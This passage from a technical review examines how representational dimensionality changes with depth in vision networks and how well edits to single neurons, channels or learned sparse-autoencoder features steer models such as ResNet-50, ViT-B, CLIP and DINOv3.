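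With 384 blocks, the accumulated corrections were 14 times as large as the skip term in the second design but only 2.4 times as large in the first. Everett also tested whether normalization directly reduces rank. Rescaling a vector to a fixed length removes one direction from the Jacobian, which Feng and colleagues list as a cause of rank loss. In Everett's networks, this loss was at most 0.4% of the full rank, so the placement of normalization matters far more.

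The effective rank before training predicted which of these networks could learn CIFAR-10. Accuracy dropped towards chance when this rank had fallen to 1–2% of the width. CIFAR-10 is an easy task, so this result shows whether a network can train at all, but not how much its final accuracy depends on rank.

### Width inside a block

The fourfold expansion inside a transformer's feedforward blocks also helps to preserve rank. With random weights, ReLU switches off about half of the expanded units for any given input. A block of width 768 without expansion would have only about 384 active units, limiting the rank of its own Jacobian to about that number. A twofold expansion leaves about 768, just enough for full rank, but some directions remain extremely weak. A fourfold expansion leaves about 1,536 and makes the response more even across directions.

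The second matrix also limits another kind of narrowing. ReLU outputs are never negative, so their average points partly in the direction where all units are positive. Without a second matrix, every block adds this same direction to the skip connection, and it comes to dominate the activations. A second matrix maps it to a different random direction in each block. After 512 blocks, one direction accounted for essentially all of the squared activation in the networks with one matrix, compared with 70% in those with two.

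This dominant direction is the mean activation across inputs, so a depth profile based on the covariance matrix wouldn't show this collapse.

Skip connections raised the effective rank of small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, which is consistent with the theory. But those measurements were of activations after training, while most of Everett's results are about Jacobians before training. The analysis also leaves out attention and batch normalization, so it can't explain why the participation ratio rises and then falls in trained vision transformers, or why ResNets without skip connections keep so much of their rank.

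### Which explanations make predictions

Only some of these explanations predict the shape of a depth profile. The product rule predicts that the exact Jacobian rank never rises with depth, and Everett's theory predicts how much effective rank the Jacobian keeps at the start of training. Neither predicts the linear dimension of activations across different photographs.

If its conditions hold, neural collapse predicts the final linear dimension, but not the layer where narrowing begins. One could test this prediction by training the same wide network on 10, 100 and 1,000 equally distinct classes until the variation within classes almost disappears. The final participation ratios should approach 9, 99 and 999. Much lower values for the larger numbers of classes would favour low-rank bias as an explanation.

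The Random Hierarchy Model predicts which differences should disappear first, but only for data whose hierarchy is known. For photographs, researchers would first have to decide which edits count as low-level synonyms, then check whether the effects of those edits fade in the predicted order.

The rescaling account correctly predicted an early rise for the brightened digits. For ImageNet, it still mostly fits a rise that researchers had already measured. A stronger test would be to remove the dominant differences in brightness and contrast from the photographs, retrain the network and check whether the rise shrinks. None of these theories predicts the peak in intrinsic dimension at a relative depth of 0.2 to 0.4 found in the original measurements of VGGs and ResNets.

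## Changing single neurons and channels at different depths

A layer's dimensionality limits how fully an edit along one direction can reproduce a change in activations. An edit to a single neuron is further limited because the network's design fixes the neuron's axis, and the desired change may lie in other directions.

### How much of a change one neuron can reproduce

Suppose a set of edits changes the activations of a five-neuron layer, and the second-moment matrix of those changes (their covariance matrix, but without subtracting the mean) has eigenvalues 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The eigenvalues sum to 8, the average squared length of the changes. Moving each image's activations by the right amount along the strongest direction reproduces half of this total.

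An editor who is limited to one neuron can set it to the value it would take after the edit and leave the other four alone. The share this reproduces depends on how the strongest direction lies across the neurons. If $v_i$ is the weight of neuron $i$ in that direction, and the squared weights add up to 1, the neuron's share of the squared change is

$$\frac{1+3v_i^2}{8}.$$

Every neuron's numerator is at least 1 because all five directions have eigenvalues of at least 1. The extra 3 comes from the strongest direction, and each neuron's share of it is proportional to its squared weight in that direction.

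| Strongest direction | Average squared change of each neuron | Share of the best neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Along one neuron | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 50% |
| Evenly across two neurons | 2.5, 2.5, 1, 1, 1 | 31% |
| Evenly across all five | 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6 | 20% |

The best neuron never does better than the best direction. In a layer of five neurons, it does at least a fifth as well. With $n$ neurons the minimum is $1/n$, so the gap can be much larger in a real network.

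Even when a change to a layer is one-dimensional, single neurons may each reproduce very little of it. Suppose an edit moves a layer of a thousand neurons along one direction that weights every neuron equally. That direction reproduces the whole change, but each neuron reproduces only 0.1% of it. If the direction is random instead, the best neuron typically reproduces about 1%.

The editor could compensate by pushing one neuron further than any image would. If the output is the sum of the thousand activations, moving one neuron a thousand times its normal distance affects the output as much as the original change. But this edit is about 32 times as long as the original change, and later layers may respond differently to such an extreme value.

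High dimensionality doesn't rule out single-neuron edits. If each change moves only one neuron, editing that neuron reproduces the change completely, even when the changes together span many dimensions and each needs a different neuron. The usefulness of single-neuron edits therefore depends on whether the changes line up with the neurons' axes, which no dimension count measures.

### Neurons compared with other directions

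The best real counterpart to this calculation is a comparison of AlexNet's neurons with its principal components by Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*. In the first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 neurons, 42 components held 80% of the variance across images. The 2,782 neurons with the most variance were needed to reach the same share. If all the neurons had equal variance, about 3,277 would be needed, so the variance is spread almost evenly over the neurons.

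Principal components always hold more variance in this comparison because they are by definition the directions with the most variance, so the informative result is the size of the gap. Dey and colleagues also removed components or neurons one at a time, starting with those that had the most variance, and in most layers accuracy fell faster when they removed components. This is partly because removing each component also removes much more of the variance. That is an advantage for someone who can make only a few edits, but it doesn't show that removing components reduces accuracy more than removing neurons when the same amount of variance is removed.

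These figures describe differences between photographs, and the changes that follow an edit to one photograph could line up with neurons better or worse.

Other comparisons test whether a direction corresponds to something a person can recognise. In 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* reported that images that strongly activate a random direction have as much in common as images that strongly activate a single neuron, and concluded that neurons are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer. *Feature Visualization* later found neurons slightly easier to interpret than random directions. Neither comparison included directions chosen to fit the data.

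In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) chose directions to fit a layer's activations. They grouped the activations of an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 into 256 clusters, which they used to define 256 directions, as many as the layer has channels. For each direction and each channel, they measured the similarity among the five images that activated it most strongly. These images were more alike for the directions than for the channels. The advantage was largest when similarity was measured by colour and smaller when it was measured by category. Klindt and colleagues used an early layer because their automatic measure agreed best with human judgements there, so the result gives little evidence about late channels.

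In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) looked for seven properties in the first two layers of InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier: the frequency, angle and phase of striped patterns, and four colour contrasts. They took this list from other researchers' descriptions of the individual neurons. They compared principal components with independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently of one another and need not be perpendicular. The paper is sometimes grouped with the comparisons above, but it did not test neurons directly.

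With 16 directions each, independent component analysis found all seven properties in both layers. Principal components missed two in the first layer and one in the second. In a set of artificial filters whose properties were known in advance, principal components also missed the angle. A direction with a lot of variance can therefore mix several properties, which would make it poorly suited to changing only one of them. But the researchers judged by eye whether a direction showed a property, and they did not edit any activations.

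### The dispute over class-selective neurons

Removing a neuron tests its effect on the network more directly than inspecting it. In 2018 this method led to a dispute about neurons that respond mostly to one class. The usual selectivity index is

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all the other classes. A neuron with averages of 9 and 1 has a selectivity of 0.8.

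Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed units one at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. In early layers, more selective units tended to matter less, and in later layers a unit's selectivity was unrelated to its importance. They found that networks that generalised better relied less on single directions. If that is a general rule, better networks should be harder to control through one neuron.

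In their reply, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou and colleagues (2018) agreed that removing one unit barely changes accuracy averaged over all classes, but found that it often considerably lowers accuracy on a few of them. For example, removing a unit that responded to beds made the network much worse at recognizing classes that involve beds.

Both results can be true of the same unit. In a network with 1,000 equally common classes, if removing a unit cuts accuracy for one class from 80% to 30% and leaves the others unchanged, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. Overall accuracy is the right measure of how much a network depends on a unit. Editing the network's response to one class requires measuring accuracy for that class and, separately, for all the others.

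Redundancy complicates the dispute further. Suppose a class score is the sum of two neurons' activations, capped at 1, and both activations are 1. Removing either neuron leaves the score at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. Testing the neurons one at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters. Leavitt and Morcos raised this problem in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) and avoided it by training networks with a penalty on selectivity. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they summarise the result as showing that networks do not need to learn class selectivity and that learning it can make them worse.

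This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' results, because a network can use selective units without needing them. It also means that someone editing a network can't count on finding such units. Two networks with the same accuracy could differ in how much single units control single classes.

A unit's strongest responses also don't fully predict what an edit will do. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) found that a neuron affects the output fairly evenly across all its inputs, not only the images that activate it most. A unit that seems to detect beds may also affect the output for many pictures without beds, so removing it could have side effects that can't be predicted from its top images.

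### Measuring the contribution of each channel

The studies in this dispute chose units by their activations and then measured the effect of removing them. Melander and colleagues' method, CODEC (contribution decomposition), uses contributions, which estimate each channel's effect on the output before it is removed.

The score here is that of the class ResNet-50 ranks first for a given photograph. The simplest way to estimate a neuron's contribution to this score is to multiply the neuron's activation by the derivative of the score with respect to that activation. But suppose the score rises with neuron A until A reaches 1, then stays at 1. If the photograph gives A an activation of 3, the derivative is zero, so the estimated contribution is too, even though the score would be 0 without A.

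Melander and colleagues instead use integrated gradients, which follows the network while the input changes in ten steps from a baseline image to the photograph. If $h_j^{(k)}$ is the activation of neuron $j$ at step $k$ and $y$ is the score, the contribution is

$$C_j \approx \sum_{k=1}^{10} \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\bigg|_{k}\,\big(h_j^{(k)}-h_j^{(k-1)}\big).$$

If A rises by 0.3 at each step, the derivative is 1 for the first three steps and 0 for the rest. The contribution is 0.9, close to the true value of 1. With enough steps, the contributions of all the neurons in a layer add up to the total change in the score, so a channel's contribution is the sum of its neurons' contributions across positions. Melander and colleagues computed these sums for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images at blocks throughout the network.

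Contributions became both sparser and higher-dimensional with depth. For sparsity, the researchers used the Hoyer index. For $n$ channels it equals

$$\frac{\sqrt n-\lVert c\rVert_1/\lVert c\rVert_2}{\sqrt n-1},$$

where $\lVert c\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute contributions and $\lVert c\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The index is 0 if all channels contribute equally and 1 if only one contributes. For dimension, they averaged the contributions over the images of each class and counted the principal components needed for 95% of the variance.

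Sparsity and dimensionality can both rise with depth. Suppose each layer has 100 channels and the network distinguishes 25 classes. In an early layer, the classes form five groups of five, and each group depends equally on its own 20 channels. The sparsity index is 0.61, and the class averages span four dimensions. In a later layer, each class depends equally on its own four channels. The index rises to 0.89, and the class averages span 24 dimensions.

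Contributions, unlike activations, also depend on the target class, which is whichever class ranks first. After the last block of ResNet-50, a channel affects each class score only through a single weight, so its contribution uses a different weight for each target class. A channel that is equally active for spiders and violins can still raise one score and lower the other. This probably helps explain why the class averages of contributions have more dimensions than those of activations.

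The growing width of the layers may account for part of both trends. If 20 channels contribute equally and the others contribute nothing, the Hoyer index is 0.77 in a layer of 256 channels and 0.92 in a layer of 2,048. A rising index therefore shows that a smaller share of the channels matters for each image, but the number of channels that matter could stay the same or grow. Representations in the wider late layers can also have more dimensions.

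A third trend bears more directly on edits. In early layers, channels that strongly raised the score at some positions tended to strongly lower it at others, but this link weakened with depth. Suppose an early channel adds 5 to the score at some positions and subtracts 4.5 at others. Removing the whole channel lowers the score by about 0.5, while removing it only at the positions where it raises the score would lower it by 5. Removing a whole late channel with the same positive part and no negative part has a much larger effect, because there is nothing to cancel the drop.

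### Removing and keeping channels at each depth

To choose channels for an edit, Melander and colleagues first trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions of each layer. The autoencoder represents these contributions as sums of modes, which are groups of channels that tend to contribute together. For each class, they found the mode most correlated with that class. They then either removed the channels with the largest weights in that mode or kept only those channels.

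The black widow spider experiment used the two best-matching modes. Removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced recognition of black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. With only selected channels kept, the network could recognise black widows and little else. Across classes, channels chosen from contributions were more reliable targets than channels chosen from activations, and fewer had to be removed to eliminate recognition of a class.

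These edits change groups of channels. In ResNet-50, 2% of the channels is about 5 in the first stage and 41 in the last. Modes were also more closely correlated with classes than single channels were, which suggests that editing one channel would often not be enough. Melander and colleagues do not report the effect of removing only the best channel at each depth.

The edits became more selective in later layers. Across four blocks spread over the network, removing 25% or 50% of the channels harmed the target class more, relative to other classes, in deeper blocks. This held for every autoencoder setting tested. Removing the channels of all dog-related modes together from the last few blocks left the network unable to recognise dogs, although it recognised most other things about as well as before.

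Selectivity rose sharply between blocks 6 and 7, which Melander and colleagues suggest could reflect a change in how the network represents meaning. A simpler reason may be that the network gets wider. If the block numbers start at zero, as they do in one of the paper's figures, ResNet-50 doubles its channels from 512 to 1,024 at block 7 and halves its grid on each side, so removing the same percentage of channels removes twice as many. Width can't be the whole explanation, since the network also doubles its channels at two other points. Removing a fixed number of channels at every block would be a better test.

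The results for ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, depend on which part of a block the edit changes. Melander and colleagues treated each of a token's numbers as a channel and summed over tokens. When they edited the tokens leaving each block, the edits generally became more selective with depth if the channels were chosen by their contributions, but not if they were chosen by their activations. In the deeper half of the network, removing the channels that were most active for a class harmed performance on other classes more than on the class itself. The researchers suggest that some of these channels suppress the class they respond to. If so, choosing late channels by what activates them could have the opposite of the intended effect.

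Inside the feedforward layers, edits were more selective than the baseline in later blocks, but their selectivity fell back to the baseline in the last blocks. The modes there were still closely correlated with classes, so the channels still carried class information, but the output no longer depended on them much. Skip connections also limit the effect of such edits. Removing an entire feedforward or attention layer in one block lowered performance by only about 10%, because the skip connection carried most of the information past it.

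The transformer results are less certain than those for ResNet-50 because each layer had only six trials, with ten classes per trial and ten images per class, and because summing over tokens may not suit a transformer. In both networks, the modes came only from positive contributions, so the experiments did not test for channels that lower a class score.

### Swapping channels in the first layer

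Some strong single-channel effects occur in early layers. In *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, Coppola and Lee (2024) used patching to test individual channels in the first convolutional layer of three networks. They made adversarial copies of images that each network classified correctly, with small pixel changes designed to cause mistakes. They then ran each original image through the network, replacing a few first-layer channels with those from its adversarial copy.

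| Network | Images | Channels in the layer | Channels replaced | Largest fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network | Handwritten 3s and 7s | 16 | 7 | More than 70% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 16 | 1 | 19% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 16 | 3 | 98% |
| EfficientNetV2 | Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 32 | 4 | More than 50% |

In ResNet-20, changing most of the 560 possible sets of three channels out of 16 barely affected accuracy, but changing a few of them ruined it. The channels with the largest effects tended to have filters with larger weights, which amplify what the pixel change adds.

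The number of channels that must be replaced also depends on how the input was changed. Coppola and Lee repeated the ResNet-20 experiment with two other methods for making adversarial images. With both, they had to replace nearly all 16 channels to lower accuracy by a comparable amount, although the ranking of the channel combinations by their effect on the class scores was almost the same. So even for a single layer of one network, a statement such as "three channels control this layer" would be true only for some kinds of input change.

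Making a classifier wrong is easier than controlling its errors, because the edit can push the scores towards any other class. An edit that removes only the black widow class has to leave the other 999 classes unaffected. First-layer channels detect simple patterns that almost every class uses, so a strong effect there will usually be broad. Coppola and Lee didn't test later layers, so their results can't show whether the effect of a swap grows or shrinks with depth.

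### When late edits work better

In convolutional classifiers, editing a few channels to stop the network from recognising one class or a group of related classes seems to work better in later layers. The evidence from ResNet-50 is fairly good for groups of channels and weaker for single channels. The unit that responded to beds shows that changing a single unit can be enough to seriously impair recognition of a few classes, but not how often this happens at each depth.

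The measurements in ResNet-50 suggest that edits are more selective in late layers because channels and classes match better there. Each class depends on a smaller share of the channels, and a channel's effects at different positions cancel less. The common summary would attribute this advantage to a drop in the number of dimensions, but contributions have more dimensions in ResNet-50's late layers. A late layer with few dimensions but a poor match between channels and classes could be as hard to edit through single neurons as the layer of a thousand neurons that all move together.

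The advantage should disappear if several late channels do the same job, since the others can make up for the removed one. It may also be absent in networks whose training discourages class-selective units. It did disappear in the last feedforward layers of ViT-B.

Late layers are also a poor place to edit a property that the network has mostly discarded. In the video model V-JEPA2-G, for example, changing the hue had a considerably smaller relative effect in deeper layers. Early layers respond more to hue, but imitating a hue change there would probably mean editing several channels and accepting effects on many classes.

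None of these experiments tests whether changing neurons or channels can make a network identify an object that isn't in the photograph. Keeping only the black widow channels lets a network recognise black widows in photographs that contain them. Making it classify a photograph of a violin as a black widow would require raising the right channels by the right amounts, and the channels whose removal does the most damage may not be enough.

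## Changing single learned features at different depths

Researchers can change activations along a direction learned from data instead of changing a single neuron. Such a direction can represent an image property encoded across hundreds of neurons.

### Finding and editing a direction

One way to find a direction is to train a linear probe on labelled examples. In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) trained probes to predict how far each patch of a photograph is from the camera, using the patch's 768 activations. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and the weights form the direction.

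A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few of them:

$$x \approx b+\sum_k z_k d_k .$$

Here $b$ is roughly the average activation vector, $d_k$ is the direction of the $k$-th feature, and $z_k$ is that feature's activation, which is zero for most features. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the layer has dimensions. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) learned 49,152 directions per layer in CLIP's vision transformer, whose layers are 768 wide (*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*).

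Let $h$ be the activation vector and $\hat w$ a unit vector in the feature's direction, so that $h\cdot\hat w$ is the component of $h$ along that direction. Adding a multiple of $\hat w$ to $h$ strengthens the feature. Subtracting the component removes the feature and gives $h-(h\cdot\hat w)\hat w$. Patching replaces the component with the one from the activations on another image.

Suppose the three-neuron layer has activations (4, 3, 5) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The component along this direction is 4.8, and removing it leaves (1.12, −0.84, 5). If the other image has a component of 10, patching that in instead gives (7.12, 7.16, 5). Removal made neuron B negative, but a layer that ends with ReLU never outputs negative values, so even a simple edit can produce activations that no image would. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) describes a milder form of removal for vision transformers,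 which subtracts the component only from image patches where it is positive and has an adjustable strength.

With a sparse autoencoder, one could change $z_k$ and pass the new sum on to the next layer. But the sum only approximates the original activations, so this would also lose everything the autoencoder missed. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, measured this loss in a version of CLIP. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 39.5% or lower in the three versions that passed on the autoencoder's output. It is safer to keep the original activations and add only the difference that the edit makes:

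$$h' = h+(\gamma-1)\,z_k d_k .$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes the feature, and setting $\gamma$ to 2 doubles it. When Chatzoudis and colleagues added their edit this way, accuracy rose slightly, to 58.1%.

### Matching a high-dimensional change with one direction

High dimensionality need not defeat an edit along one direction if the editor cares about only one output. Let $y$ be a class score and $g$ its gradient, the list of derivatives of $y$ with respect to the layer's activations. A small activation change $\delta$ changes the score by approximately $g\cdot\delta$. The editor can instead make the change

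$$e=\frac{g\cdot\delta}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g ,$$

which has the same effect, because $g\cdot e=g\cdot\delta$. Any part of $\delta$ perpendicular to $g$ leaves the score as it is, so the edit can omit it. For the same reason, $e$ is never longer than $\delta$.

For example, suppose the score is A + 2B − C, so the gradient is (1, 2, −1). The changes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) span all three dimensions and change the score by 1, 2 and −1. Adding 1/6, 1/3 and −1/6 of the gradient to the activations changes the score by the same amounts. The earlier calculation of how much one neuron can reproduce gave much lower figures because it measured the whole activation change instead of its effect on one score.

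A learned feature rarely points exactly along the gradient $g$. An edit along any direction that isn't perpendicular to $g$ can still produce the same effect, but it has to be longer. If the cosine of the angle between that direction and $g$ is 0.1, the edit must be ten times as long as one along $g$.

Gradients are less reliable for predicting the effects of large edits because the gradient changes as the activations change. Suppose the score is A × B, where A and B are activations that both start at 1, so the gradient is (1, 1). If A rises to 1.1 and B falls to 0.9, the gradient predicts no effect, and the score falls by only 0.01. If A rises to 2 and B falls to 0, the gradient still predicts no effect, but the score falls from 1 to 0.

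The match also holds for only one output. Suppose the layer with the score A + 2B − C has a second output, B + C. The change (1, 0, 0) doesn't affect B + C, but the edit that replaces this change raises B + C by 1/6. Matching several outputs at once can take as many directions as there are outputs. Bond and colleagues found an effective rank of about 270 for DINOv2's final class token, so one direction there could match only a small part of what an arbitrary change does.

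Finally, a learned feature is a fixed direction, while the gradient usually differs from image to image. The argument shows that each image has some direction that works, but not that the same direction works for all of them.

### When edited activations resemble no image

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tried to change one learned feature of DINOv3's final class token by editing patch tokens one block earlier. They compared two kinds of edit with the same total length. Gradient edits followed the gradient of the target feature, while sparse-autoencoder edits combined 8, 128 or 256 patch features, each weighted by its effect on the target.

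They measured the effect on the target inside the network. They also decoded the edited patches into a picture, ran the picture through the network and measured the target again. The table gives the length of each edit relative to the length of all the patch activations together.

| Edit | Length | Change in target inside the network | Change after decoding and re-encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1% | 180.9 | 28.7 |
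| 8 features | 1% | 21.1 | 4.7 |
| 128 features | 1% | 44.8 | 11.4 |
| 256 features | 1% | 50.7 | 12.6 |
| Gradient | 3% | 342.5 | −18.5 |
| 8 features | 3% | 30.3 | 13.7 |
| 128 features | 3% | 91.1 | 31.9 |
| 256 features | 3% | 99.8 | 33.9 |

Inside the network, the gradient edit was by far the most effective, as expected from the argument. Tripling its length slightly less than doubled its effect, so the effect was no longer proportional to the length. At that length, the decoded picture had collapsed and lowered the target instead of raising it. The feature edits were weaker but kept working.

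The collapse may result as much from the decoder as from DINOv3, because the decoder learned to reconstruct ordinary images. Someone who edits the network directly, only to change its output, can ignore the decoded picture and rely on the internal effect. But the test with the decoded picture is more relevant when an edit is meant to represent a visible change in the image, such as a paler tail on a bird.

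### How long an edit lasts

An edit in an early layer can affect the output only if its effect persists through the later layers. Sanghavi tested this with photographs of indoor scenes in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained only to classify images. Probes predicted distance best at layer 8, with an average error of 0.875 metres.

For 20 pairs of photographs with very different distances, Sanghavi patched the component along the probe's direction at one layer and left the other 767 dimensions unchanged. Each later layer's own probe then made new predictions. The table shows how far these predictions moved towards the distances in the other photograph, where 100% is a complete move.

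| Edited layer | One layer later | Two layers later | Four layers later | At layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 5% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 54% | 32% | 17% | 6% |
| 8 | 76% | 40% | 18% | 18% |
| 11 | 48% | – | – | 48% |

Sanghavi concludes that later blocks partly recompute distance from the rest of the activations, which still describe the original scene. That is plausible, but the loss could also arise if the probes' directions change between layers. A skip connection carries the edit forward unless the block cancels it, but the next probe may read a different direction. Suppose the block ignores the edit, and the two probes have equally long weight vectors and measure the same difference between the photographs. The share that survives is then the cosine of the angle between their directions. Angles of about 83 and 40 degrees would give 12% and 76%, without any recomputation. Sanghavi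 doesn't report these angles.

The direction at layer 1 may also have little to do with distance. At layer 3 the probe's error was still 1.08 metres, about the same as the best result from a network with random weights. Sanghavi suggests that probes on the random network use position in the picture, since objects at the bottom of an indoor photograph are usually closer to the camera. If the layer 1 probe does the same, there is little reason to expect later layers to preserve its direction.

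Dimensionality explains this pattern poorly. Majhi found that the participation ratio of ViT-B/16 rose over the first three quarters of the network, so if high linear dimension weakened edits, edits to early layers should have lasted longest. Instead, persistence rose up to layer 8. The comparison is loose because Majhi used CIFAR-10 images, and neither study measured how many dimensions are used to represent changes in distance. Still, recomputation, changes in the feature's direction across layers, and a poor early probe are all better explanations than the layer's overall dimension.

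In another test, Sanghavi removed the probe's direction, and the error rose by 49% to 165%, depending on the layer. An increase was almost inevitable because, without that component, the probe predicts the same value, its constant, for every patch. The size of the increase depends on how far this constant is from the real distances, so it doesn't show how many directions encode distance at each layer. Both tests also measure only what probes can read, so they don't show whether the edit changed the network's classification.

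### Removing a feature from the last layer

No later computation can undo an edit to the last layer before the class scores. Each score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so its gradient is the same for every image and the gradient argument holds for changes of any size. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) worked at this layer in a ResNet-18 and a ViT-B/16, both fine-tuned on Imagenette, a dataset with ten classes that are easy to tell apart.

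Flovik trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations and picked the feature that was most active on average for a class. To suppress it, he reduced the classifier's weights:

$$w'_{ij}=w_{ij}\,\max(0,\,1-\alpha|c_j|).$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ to class $i$, $c_j$ is the neuron's weight in the feature's direction, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. The factor is the same for every class, so the edit has the same effect as shrinking the activation of neuron $j$. Editing one feature therefore changes the activations of many neurons, in a direction that differs for each image.

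Suppressing the church feature reduced accuracy on churches to near zero and hardly affected the other nine classes. The same method worked for the other classes and in the transformer. In the ResNet, subtracting a fixed multiple of the feature's direction from the activations worked about as well, as did ROME, a weight edit based on a single example image. Since ROME uses no autoencoder, the success is due more to the layer and the task than to the learned feature.

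Neural collapse may explain the small side effects. If the ten class directions are equally spaced, moving the activations against one of them lowers that class's score and raises each of the other nine by one ninth of that amount, so the ranking of those nine stays the same.

Suppressing features that several classes share had less consistent effects. Suppressing a "tower" feature made the network worse at recognising petrol pumps, left churches largely unaffected and slightly improved accuracy on chain saws. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, one feature responded to babies, boys and girls. In the same network, suppressing the main feature for aquarium fish had the intended effect, but strong edits also changed accuracy on other classes. Fixed-direction edits had nearly the same side effects.

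The results also depended on the batch size used in fine-tuning. With batches of 8 to 16 images, Flovik could suppress every class, but with batches of 64 to 128, even strong edits failed to suppress some classes. He derived a formula for the edit strength needed to cancel a class's evidence, assuming that no weight reaches zero. This assumption mostly held in the ResNet but failed for most images in the transformer, where the formula greatly underestimated the required strength.

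### Edits at different layers of CLIP

Joseph and colleagues tested both single features and groups of features in CLIP. In the single-feature test, they set one feature to a fixed value in every patch and measured how this changed the probabilities CLIP assigned to 5,000 words. Their steerability score is about $1/n$ if the edit moves all the probability evenly onto $n$ words. They counted a feature as steerable if its score exceeded 0.10, which corresponds to fewer than ten words.

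At the last layer, 1,322 of 12,000 features (11%) passed, and about 100 moved all the probability to a single word. The edits were extreme, at a strength beyond which the output stopped changing. Typically, 10–15% of features passed in the deeper layers.

In a sample of a quarter of the last layer's features and neurons, changing single features could steer the output towards about 550 of the words, compared with about 50 for single neurons. But the sample contained 12,288 features and only 192 neurons, so neurons yielded more words per edit tried. The autoencoder's advantage here is the much larger number of directions it offers.

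Joseph and colleagues then removed groups of features to correct two misleading associations. In the first task, CLIP classified faces as male or female and did worst on a group for which blond hair was misleading. In the second, it distinguished waterbirds from landbirds when the background suggested the wrong answer. The table shows accuracy on the worst group for edits that lowered accuracy in other groups by at most 4%.

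| Layer | Faces, features removed | Faces, neurons removed | Birds, features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 77.8% | 77.8% | 22.4% |
| 0 | 81.7% | 80.0% | 22.4% |
| 3 | 83.3% | 77.8% | 34.0% |
| 5 | 80.6% | 77.8% | 36.6% |
| 7 | 84.4% | 80.0% | 28.7% |
| 9 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 22.7% |
| 11 | 83.3% | 79.4% | 23.8% |

Layer 9 worked best for faces and layer 5 for birds. Joseph and colleagues suggest that a diffuse property such as the background is easier to isolate in early layers, before it mixes with other features, while a local one such as hair colour is easier to isolate in later ones. Removing neurons never improved the result for birds.

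The ranking of layers for faces is uncertain. The percentages are consistent with a worst-performing group of 180 images, so layers 7 and 9 would differ by only four faces. Each figure is also the best of several autoencoders, which favours lucky results. When the edit wasn't allowed to reduce overall accuracy, the best results were only 81.1% for faces and 24.6% for birds.

A third task used images with a misleading word written on them. Removing 495 features from the last layer raised accuracy from 54% to 79% on one test set and by four to six percentage points on two others. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell by 0.7 points. The 495 features are 1% of the dictionary, but their directions could span almost two thirds of the layer's 768 dimensions, so these results are not evidence that one direction is enough.

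### One feature compared with several

Joseph and colleagues tested single features and groups of features on different tasks, so their results don't show which works better. Gu and colleagues came closer to a comparison, but they measured the effects on different targets. After decoding and re-encoding, edits to a single patch feature moved that feature in the intended direction 64.4% of the time, while group edits did so for a feature of the class token 87.0% of the time.

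The edits in the earlier table are easier to compare because they have the same target and length. At a length of 3%, increasing the group from 8 to 128 features raised the effect after re-encoding from 13.7 to 31.9, but adding another 128 raised it only to 33.9. The group edits became more selective than the gradient edit once they included more than about 32 features. Choosing features that were active in the image also made strong edits more stable. When Gu and colleagues ranked features only by their influence on the target, 96% of the top 128 were inactive in the edited patches.

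Even a group edit moves the whole layer along a single direction for any one image. The chosen features add up to one vector per patch, and one strength value scales all these vectors together. Adding features improves the direction, which can also differ between images, unlike the direction of a single feature.

Chatzoudis and colleagues' method also reduces many features to one direction. They multiplied all of an image's active features by the same factor, which is nearly the same as pushing its activations away from those of the average image. On CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy from 61.1% to 64.5%. Using similar images with known labels to choose what to amplify raised it to 82.0%, but using the same labels without an autoencoder gave 81.9%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the version without an autoencoder was more accurate, at 80.4% compared with 73.3% with one. Most of the benefit therefore came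 from knowing which direction to choose.

### Dimensionality and edit success in the same layers

None of these studies measured both the dimensionality of a layer's activations and the success of single-feature edits there. Joseph and colleagues counted active features, the nearest substitute. Patch tokens typically had 300 to 700 active features, while the class token went from having few to having many around layers 6 and 7. But this count depends heavily on how the autoencoder was trained. For one part of layer 5, weakening the sparsity penalty raised it from 368 to 1,841. Melander and colleagues measured both dimensionality and the effects of edits for groups of channels. In ResNet-50, the dimension of contributions and the selectivity of edits both rose with depth.

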